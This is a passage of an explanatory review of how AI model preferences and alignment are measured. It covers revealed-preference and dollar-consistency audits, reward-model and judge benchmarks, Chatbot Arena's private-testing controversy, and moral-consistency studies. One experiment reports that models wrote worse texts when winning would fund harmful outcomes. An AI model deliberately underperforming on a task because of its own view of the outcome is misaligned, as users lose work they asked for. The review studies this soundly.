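On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's fruit and kept $2. Monday's choice implies a preference for the first basket and Tuesday's for the second, so no fixed utility function in which more fruit is better can explain both. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer chains across many purchases. If purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function can explain them, though not necessarily a sensible one. For example, a shopper who spends everything on apples every day satisfies GARP.

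Mazeika and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models behaved rationally on similar small tasks. One of these is STEER, a wider set of tests for economic rationality by Raman and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues point out that such studies cover narrow choices, such as a handful of budgets, so they can't show whether a single scale accounts for a model's preferences in general.

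### An audit in dollars

Researchers can also use prices to test the size of a preference directly. Some shopping and planning systems ask a language model how much a person would pay for something, then use the answers to choose on that person's behalf. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such answers fit a single dollar scale.

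They gave six models a short description of a person's wishes, such as wanting a cheap flight above all, and asked two kinds of question. The first is the most the person would pay for an item. The second presents two offers with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Ford and colleagues assume that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. The answer to the second question should then be

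(value of B − price of B) − (value of A − price of A).

Suppose two flights, A and B, both cost $250, and the model says that the person would pay up to $300 for A and $360 for B. B is then worth $60 more to the person, so its price could rise by that much before they stopped preferring it. If the model answers $25 when asked directly how much B's price could rise, the discrepancy is $35, or 14% of the $250 price.

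Their other local test uses only direct comparisons. If B is worth $25 more than A, then the steps from A to a third flight and from that flight to B should also add up to $25. If the answers for those two steps are $15 and $20, the discrepancy is $10.

Ford and colleagues also assigned each item a single dollar value, choosing the values that best fit all of a model's answers about one person in one domain. They asked each question 15 times in separate conversations and averaged the answers, so random variation accounts for little of any large error. The table gives the typical remaining error in dollars and as a share of the average price.

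| Model | Hotels (per night) | Apartments (monthly rent) | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $104.0 (18.9%) | $47.5 (2.0%) | $7.7 (2.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $105.7 (19.2%) | $51.7 (2.2%) | $14.6 (4.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $109.2 (19.9%) | $38.3 (1.6%) | $16.9 (4.6%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $127.6 (23.2%) | $73.9 (3.2%) | $10.9 (3.0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $198.0 (36.0%) | $142.3 (6.1%) | $18.1 (4.9%) |
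| Qwen 3.6 27B | $247.2 (44.9%) | $65.3 (2.8%) | $18.4 (5.0%) |

Each model was tested on nine combinations of person and domain. A single scale of value failed to explain the choices of five models in all nine combinations, and Qwen's choices in four.

The hotel figures may reflect the test's design rather than a weaker understanding of hotels. The hotel test has only three kinds of room, so three values have to fit the answers to 23 questions, while the flight test has 19 values for 38 questions. Hotel prices were also extreme, at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night for rooms rated from half a star to five stars. The formula subtracts price from value without considering a person's budget, so someone who can't spend $1,000 on a room might reasonably give answers that don't fit it.

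The local tests show where the answers conflict. The columns for the two tests give the share of comparisons with a statistically significant discrepancy. In a reversal, the model clearly favours one offer in one kind of question and a different offer in the other.

| Model | Direct answer against stated values (%) | Direct answer against two steps (%) | Reversals against stated values |
|---|---|---|---|
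| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4 | 68.8 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1 | 53.1 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3 | 38.5 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6 | 39.6 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5 | 55.2 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 6.2 | 1 of 48 |

Every model's answers were less consistent across the two kinds of question than among direct comparisons alone. Qwen had the fewest significant discrepancies but the largest misfit on flights and hotels. Its answers probably varied more from call to call, which makes any given discrepancy harder to detect, so a low rejection rate can reflect noise.

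Large discrepancies rarely changed which offer looked better. About half of the 72 hotel comparisons had discrepancies that were clearly at least a quarter of the average price, but only one was a reversal. Flights had far smaller discrepancies and 12 reversals in 108 comparisons. When one offer is much better than the other, a model can misjudge the difference by $100 and still pick the same offer.

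In another test, Ford and colleagues split a change in flight time or apartment size into smaller and smaller steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average discrepancy grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. Rounding might explain some of this. If an hour saved is worth $40, each of sixteen steps is worth $2.50, and a model that rounded each step up to $5 would get a total of $80. The test used only four changes, so it doesn't establish a general pattern.

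Ford and colleagues collected no human answers. People's answers about what they would pay also depend on how the question is framed, so a model that stands in for a person might be no less consistent than the person. The audit also can't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the person wants.

### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

If a utility function describes what a model wants in the sense that people want things, those wants should affect more than the model's answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by offering each model its preferred outcomes as rewards.

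They first fitted a separate scale for each of seven models on each of four sets of outcomes: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. All 28 scales predicted at least 88.9% of held-out choices.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own scale in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

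The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of non-tied comparisons, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, so the judges could detect better work and the models could produce it.

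| Change to the prompt | Texts compared | Wins, excluding ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the reward | Preferred against dispreferred outcome | 51.2 |
| Urging the model to do its best | With against without the urging | 76.8 |
| Calling the model "world-class" | "World-class" against "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome as the reward | Harmful against no stated outcome | 40.5 |

Models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful (last row), so the reward had some effect. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may come from that training rather than from the fitted scale.

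The main comparison may also have been too mild. In three of the four sets, even the low-ranked outcomes save someone, so the model is choosing between a good result and a better one. The policies allow a sharper contrast, because many models ranked a national abortion ban or a wider death penalty near the bottom. But a larger gap in utility did not clearly improve the writing in any of the four sets.

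The fitted scales predict some other choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A fitted scale may therefore help predict what a model will recommend, even if the model doesn't perform better when a task serves the outcomes it ranks highest.

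## How is agreement with human preferences measured?

A model's choices can fit a single scale of value without matching anyone's preferences. Most preference alignment benchmarks present a prompt with a better and a worse response and count how often a model favours the better one. But in several of the best-known suites, the labels for which response is better come mainly from answer keys, programs or other language models, so a high score isn't direct evidence that a model agrees with people.

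### A prompt and two responses

The basic test item has a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. A judge model gets the item right if it picks the chosen response, and a reward model gets it right if it gives the chosen response the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, and random guessing gets about 50%.

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that one reward model gave to three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation got 4.48. A copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" got 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake got 4.66. The model therefore ranked the correct explanation above the first wrong one by only 0.01 points, which accuracy counts as a correct judgment, and ranked it below the longer one.

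Other formats have different chance levels. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) groups one chosen response with three rejected ones, so guessing gives 25%. This format is also harder for good models. A reward model that ranks the chosen response above each rejected one 90% of the time will rank it above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³), if its mistakes are independent. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. Some of that drop must come from the format rather than from harder prompts.

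*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents each pair of responses to a judge model in both orders, because judges often favour one position. The judge counts as correct if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time.

| Format | Score from guessing (%) |
|---|---|
| Two responses, shown once | 50 |
| Two responses, both orders must be right | 25 |
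| One chosen and three rejected responses | 25 |
| One chosen response among N | 100 ÷ N |

A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, but Tan and colleagues use 50% as the chance level. They therefore describe GPT-4o with a simple prompt as no better than guessing, although its score of 50.9% is about twice what guessing would achieve. They also place nearly all the specially trained judges below chance, but only PandaLM, at 13.1%, is clearly below 25%.

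The chance level for reward models is still 50%, because they score each response separately. That makes one of the paper's main comparisons unfair. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3% and Llama-3.1-8B, used as a judge, scored 40.9%, but only the judge could lose points for giving a different verdict when the order of the responses changed.

### What the main suites control for

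*RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used suite, with 2,985 pairs on chat, reasoning and safety, many of them taken from existing datasets. Reward models now score very highly on it. Tan and colleagues found accuracies up to 97% on its mathematics and code questions, and suspect that developers trained on some of the same material.

Later suites try to control for different weaknesses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a language model with a reward model. The last column gives the best score in each suite's own paper.

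| Suite | Size | Main source of labels | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four responses | Programs, language models, manual checks | 84.1 |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Answer keys, code tests, manual checks | 70.1 |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Answer keys and code tests | 80.9 |
| PPE, preference part | 16,038 pairs | Votes by users of Chatbot Arena | 68.6 |
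| PPE, correctness part | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Answer keys and code tests | 69 |

RewardBench 2 limits familiar questions by taking about 70% of its prompts from unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The labeling method depends on the topic. For factual questions, two language models have to agree on whether a response is accurate. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checks each response. To test whether responses stay on topic, a language model slightly rewrites the prompt to produce off-topic responses. Malik and colleagues checked this method rather than every item.

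Another part, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Scores of 5.0 for red, 4.6 for green and 3.9 for brown would meet both conditions, because the gap between right and wrong (0.7) is larger than the gap between the right answers (0.4).

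The top-scoring model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 98.4% on staying on topic but 66.3% on precise instructions. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six parts, so the 160 prompts with precise instructions count as much as the 495 about staying on topic. With only 160 prompts, the margin of error on the 66.3% is about 7 points.

RewardBench 2 is still in use, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), alongside PPE and JudgeBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also uses it, but leaves out the Ties questions and uses 500 of the others to develop its method, so its averages aren't comparable with those on the original leaderboard. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a newer suite for judges of instruction-following, describes RewardBench 2 as approaching saturation, so it may not separate the best judges for much longer.

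### Style against substance

Reward models tend to favour long, neatly formatted responses. RM-Bench measures how much this bias lowers their accuracy. GPT-4o writes most of the responses, including wrong ones with subtle errors. It then produces each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

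Three of the nine comparisons are easy because the correct response also has the richer style. Three are normal because both responses have the same style. The other three are hard because the wrong response has the richer style. The top two rows show hypothetical judges that look only at style and choose at random when the styles match.

| Judge | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
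|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the richer style | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Always prefers the plainer style | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork's model had the best average but did slightly worse than chance on the hard comparisons overall, scoring 28.4% on those in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code. SOLAR had the best hard score of the top twenty models but also the worst easy score, so it probably favours plain responses rather than ignoring style. The difference between a model's easy and hard scores is therefore a better sign of style bias than the hard score alone.

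Even the normal comparisons don't fully control for length. In the chat questions, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a model that gives longer responses higher scores loses points there too. Liu, Yao and colleagues also give two sizes for the chat set, 183 in the text and 129 in the table of statistics. The total of 1,327 uses the smaller figure.

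### Correct responses and popular ones

People may prefer a response because it is correct, or because it is friendly, confident or easy to read. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first check whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both responses pass. Under this order, a judge comparing answers to "What is the capital of Spain?" should prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong, to "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. They don't trust ordinary annotators with difficult questions, because an annotator who can't follow a proof may pick whichever proof looks more convincing.

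JudgeBench uses questions with checkable answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and Tan and colleagues kept the questions where it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each judge had to pick the correct response from a pair. Because GPT-4o wrote both responses, judges can infer little from style about which is correct. The strongest judge tested, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 80.9% overall and got all 42 coding pairs right.

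This method puts a model at a disadvantage when it judges its own responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on pairs made from its own answers. The labels also depend on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right multiple-choice option through bad reasoning counts as correct.

PPE tests judges on both human preference and correctness. The preference part uses votes by 6,120 people on responses from 20 models. The correctness part tests whether a judge prefers a correct response to a wrong one from the same model. Frick and colleagues ran several judges with the ArenaHard prompt, which instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses, and the AlpacaEval prompt, which instructs it to give a verdict directly.

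| Judge and prompt | Agrees with votes (%) | Prefers the correct response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval | 65.3 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ArenaHard | 67.3 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AlpacaEval | 62.8 | 56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ArenaHard | 66.5 | 63 |

With the ArenaHard prompt, Claude got 9 points better at picking correct responses but only 2 points better at matching votes. The two abilities are related, but one can improve several times as much as the other. In the table of suites, only the preference part of PPE mainly measures preference alignment.

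### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suites that use people's votes can't expect scores near 100%, because people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A in every pair, and each label comes from one person picked at random. A judge that always picks A will match 70% of the labels on average. Picking B on some pairs would only lower its score. If q is the share of people who prefer A in a given pair, the best expected accuracy on that pair is

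max(q, 1 − q),

and the ceiling for the whole benchmark is the average over its pairs. If people split 90–10 on half the pairs and 55–45 on the rest, the ceiling is 72.5%.

A person picked at random would score lower than this ceiling. In the 70–30 case, two random people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

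A benchmark can raise its ceiling by asking several people about each pair and using the majority's choice as the label.

| People asked per pair | Ceiling, 70–30 split (%) | Ceiling, 55–45 split (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 55 |
| 3 | 78 | 57 |
| 5 | 84 | 59 |
| 9 | 90 | 62 |

This helps little with evenly divided pairs, and the labels then no longer show how divided people were.

PPE's best judge, a combination of several language models, matched 68.6% of human votes. It is unclear how close this is to the highest achievable rate, because PPE records one vote per comparison and so doesn't show how often a second person would have agreed. When Frick and colleagues ranked the 20 models by this judge's choices, the ranking had a 0.97 correlation with the one from human votes. A judge can rank models well even if it mispredicts almost a third of votes, because individual disagreements largely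 cancel out over thousands of votes.

### Whose preferences?

A majority label also doesn't show who disagreed. Ten people might split seven to three on each of ten pairs. If the same three people are always in the minority, a judge that follows the majority always agrees with the other seven and never with those three. If everyone is in the minority equally often, the judge agrees with each person 70% of the time. The majority labels and the judge's score would be the same in both cases.

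To tell such cases apart, a dataset has to record who made each choice. PRISM (2024) does this for 1,500 people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a larger dataset with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They compared both with HH, an older dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants.

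| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Typical comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Overlap between annotators lets researchers measure disagreement directly. With one annotator per prompt, as in PRISM, they can compare groups but can't see how two people judge the same responses. Community Alignment also has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, though these cover 2,215 of its annotators. A data-labelling company recruited the annotators, and the subsets are not random samples of each country.

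Even if the people are chosen carefully, a dataset can miss some of their preferences when the responses they choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model only writes secular replies, the dataset can't record the religious users' preference, however many of them take part.

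To test how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using samples that matched each country's population on several characteristics. People chose among responses that expressed different values. Some contrasted traditional, religious values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with individual self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their responses leaned towards secular and self-expressive values.

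Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores align with only 41% of people's. To get this figure, they took the lowest score any model had on each dimension, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people would choose the models' responses. A GPT-4o judge placed the models' responses on the scales, and its placements matched the labels on the hand-written responses 80% to 91% of the time.

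They also got more varied responses by asking one model for four replies that represent diverse values, instead of sampling four replies independently. This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. Models trained on the more varied sets learned whichever values the experimenters chose, beating the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while models trained on independently sampled sets stayed near 50%. The same judge model labelled the training data and scored the results, so this experiment shows that varied responses help a model learn a preference, but it doesn't show whether people liked the outcome.

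Information about the person choosing can also raise the maximum possible agreement. In the example where the same three people always disagree, a judge given each person's group could predict every choice. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on such personal preferences.

### Public voting arenas

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, collects preferences from anyone who visits the site. A visitor types a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. Visitors keep supplying new prompts, but they are self-selected, and the score doesn't distinguish between votes for a correct answer and votes for an appealing style.

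*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Its most serious charge was that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

When a company tests many versions of a model and reports the highest score, that score tends to be too high even if the versions are equally good. In an Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, each model received roughly 2,000 votes, which gave its score a margin of error of about 10 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions under those conditions, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average. If the versions really differ, picking the best is ordinary product development, but the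 winner's published score will still tend to be too high unless the site collects new votes for it.

Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data. OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all prompts and votes, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena-style questions, though ArenaHard isn't the public vote itself. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

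The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers, far more than the 47 it officially listed as removed. Removals can distort the ranking, because the Bradley–Terry formula needs enough votes linking models, directly or through shared opponents. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, limiting private tests to perhaps three at a time, and choosing and removing models by rules that treat all developers alike. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

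In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena (now called Arena) thanked the critics and said it planned improvements. It also disputed some figures, including a claim that open-source models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard. It put the share of open models at 40.9%.

The two sides seem to have counted different things. Singh and colleagues' figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models, which they count separately, gives 38.6% (8.9% plus 29.7%), close to the operators' number. This part of the reply doesn't affect the charge about private testing. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports 27 private versions, but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

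### Does a higher score lead to a better-trained model?

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance in practice depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses to each question, and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results on seven other benchmarks. This is unsurprising, since RewardBench 2 tests a similar task, picking the best of four responses.

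Training is different because the language model changes in response to the scores and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring between 49.8% and 68.5% on RewardBench 2 worked about equally well. Some of the top scorers did badly because they started from a different model than the language model did. For example, reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3, though both descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

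Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test, in which people judged models trained using reward model scores. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the top response became the chosen one and a lower-ranked response became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs and entered them in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

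The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. On Arena's scale, that lead means winning about 55% of votes against the original. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original. Five of the reward models also appear in RM-Bench's results:

| Reward model | RM-Bench average (%) | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 1176 |
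| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 1172 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 69.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 68.3 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.1 | 1204 |

Of the five reward models, the one with the highest RM-Bench average brought no gain, and the one with the lowest brought the largest gain. Five models with such close averages are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a lead of one or two points may mean little. For the nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores after training.

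PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on people's votes was the best predictor, ahead of the correctness measures. However, with nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures before choosing the best ones. Both the benchmark and the final test use Arena votes, so PPE may predict popularity on Arena better than other kinds of quality. Frick and three of his coauthors had helped develop Athene-70B, the project behind the winning reward model, though the blind voting protects the result from any bias this could cause.

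Liu, Yao and colleagues describe RM-Bench as strongly correlated with the performance of trained models, but the correlation they report, from four reward models and three kinds of task, is 0.55, with a 7% probability of seeing one at least that strong by chance. The correlation for RewardBench was 0.21.

Newer suites routinely include this kind of check, mostly with best-of-N sampling. IF-RewardBench used 15 judges to pick among eight responses and found a stronger link than for older suites. *PRMB* (2026), a suite for counselling conversations, scores the selected responses by their similarity to a reference counsellor's reply, which is a rough measure of good counselling.

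Personalized RewardBench also tested reward models in PPO training. The benchmark's scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the PPO results, compared with 0.14 and 0.03 for personalised tests built from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. All three values are multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. With that few models, none of the correlations would be statistically distinguishable from zero.

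## Why do consistency scores change between scenarios?

Consistency scores change between scenarios because models react to details that shouldn't matter, and because the options are more evenly balanced in some scenarios than in others. Part of the change isn't a fault, because calling two answers inconsistent assumes that both questions should have the same answer, and outside formal logic people often disagree about whether they should.

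### One dilemma in several versions

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who hits a deer on a forest road. The deer is badly injured and suffering. A friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely and is waiting for the driver to decide. Should the driver have the friend euthanize it?

A tester could change this question in several ways, but only the version in which the friend is about to act comes from Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

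| Change | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|
| The reply options are "A" and "B" instead of "Yes" and "No" | Yes |
| The question has "put the deer down" instead of "euthanize the deer" | Yes |
| A vet examines the deer and expects it to recover | No |
| The friend is about to do it and will go ahead unless the driver objects | Disputed |
| The person asking is a hunter, or a child | Disputed |

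A model that changes its answer from yes to no after the vet's report is responding to a relevant fact. A benchmark that counted this as a contradiction would reward models for ignoring the facts. But if the model's answer changes when the labels do, its answer to any single version shows little about how it judges the deer's case.

### Rewording and reformatting

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tested whether models give the same moral advice when a question is reworded. They took 10,000 moral questions, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from eleven models. Moral questions often have no gold label, so the researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest at 0.681, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.641.

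A score of 0.681 is hard to interpret. Two answers that give the same advice for different reasons can score low even if they don't contradict each other. The score also correlated only 0.56 with people's judgments of whether answers were equivalent. The printed formula seems to be wrong too, because it gives five identical answers a score of 2.25, or −0.25 after restoring a missing minus sign.

Bonagiri and colleagues also compared rewording a question with repeating it. Raising the temperature made answers to the same question less alike, but hardly changed how similar the answers to paraphrases were. Wording therefore still affects answers when randomness is removed.

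Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* Their dataset has about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on topics from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. Their inconsistency score is 0 if a model responds identically to every version of a question, and about 0.46 if it switches completely between two answers. Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants. On related questions about one topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people 0.29.

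But the comparison favours the models. Moore and colleagues used the probabilities a model gave to each option, but counted each person's single choice as 100%. A model that moved from 60–40 in favour to 60–40 against would score about 0.07 on their inconsistency scale, while a person who changed sides would score 0.46. Related questions can also deserve different answers. Moore and colleagues point out that someone might oppose euthanasia morally but not legally.

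In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability when they changed the answer format. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" in some versions and in the reverse order in others. The models replied with either a number or the full text of an option. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

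That threshold is lower than it sounds, because national averages leave out most of the disagreement between individuals. On a four-point scale, a model would reach it by shifting its answers one step on about a third of the questions. Still, if a change in question format shifts answers that much, it is enough to make a model look closer to one country than another.

### Close calls and easy ones

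All three studies used models from 2024 or earlier. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 established moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. It built on a 2025 PNAS paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, and that they do this far more often than people do.

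A "yes" combines three things: a verdict, a word and a place on the page. To separate them, Huang varied whether the question had "approve" or "oppose", which option came first, and whether the options were words or neutral labels such as A and B. For any pair of versions, let p₊ be the probability that a model favours killing the deer when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

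- stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- bias = p₊ − p₋.

If p₊ is 0.6 and p₋ is 0.9, the model leans towards killing the deer (stance 0.5) but also towards "no" (bias −0.3).

In each dilemma, one action serves the greater good but causes harm or breaks a moral rule. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose that action when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". A bias towards the word "no" accounted for 70 points of this gap, and a bias towards the option printed last accounted for the other 21. Turning reasoning on reduced the gap by 70 points.

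GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no gap on yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. This tendency measured 42 points with reasoning off and 22 at the highest reasoning effort tested. Huang concludes that a balanced set of yes-or-no questions can miss a large bias. The two results could also mean that a bias towards "no" cancels the bias towards affirming. Luna would then show little bias to people who ask yes-or-no questions but a lot to people who use lettered options.

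The size of the effect also depends on how close the decision is. Huang fits the formula

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) ÷ s)),

where θ is the model's stance from separate numerical ratings, m is the pull of the wording, and s is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. The sign of m depends on the version of the question.

Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. If the model has no preference between the options (θ = 0), the two versions give 66% and 34%, a gap of 32 points. If it strongly prefers one option (θ = 0.9), they give 98% and 91%, a gap of about 6 points. The susceptibility is the same in both cases, but a benchmark of easy dilemmas would make the model look far more consistent than a benchmark of hard ones.

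This may explain why most of the models Moore and colleagues tested were more consistent on uncontroversial topics. Across related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones. For the same reason, two benchmarks can't be compared by their scores alone unless their questions are about equally close.

### Acting and letting something happen

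Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes in two versions of a case. Lee and colleagues measure it by pairing the original deer question with one in which the friend will act unless stopped.

| Have the friend do it? | Stop the friend? | How the benchmark counts the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistent, the deer dies |
| No | Yes | Consistent, the deer lives on |
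| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

Their benchmark, OMIT, has 218 such pairs. The next table gives results for five of the eight models they tested, along with what coin tosses would produce.

| Model | No to both (%) | Yes to both (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
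| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| Coin tosses | 25 | 25 | 50 |

GPT-4o-mini was consistent about as often as coin flips would be, but nearly all its failures went in one direction, so they weren't random. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it was less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B because it often answered yes to both questions.

The averages depend heavily on how Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas. They had a language model answer each one from five philosophical perspectives and kept those where at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on the dilemmas they kept and 12% on a sample of those they dropped. The 30% average therefore describes contested dilemmas, where we would expect more bias if wording matters most when the choice is close.

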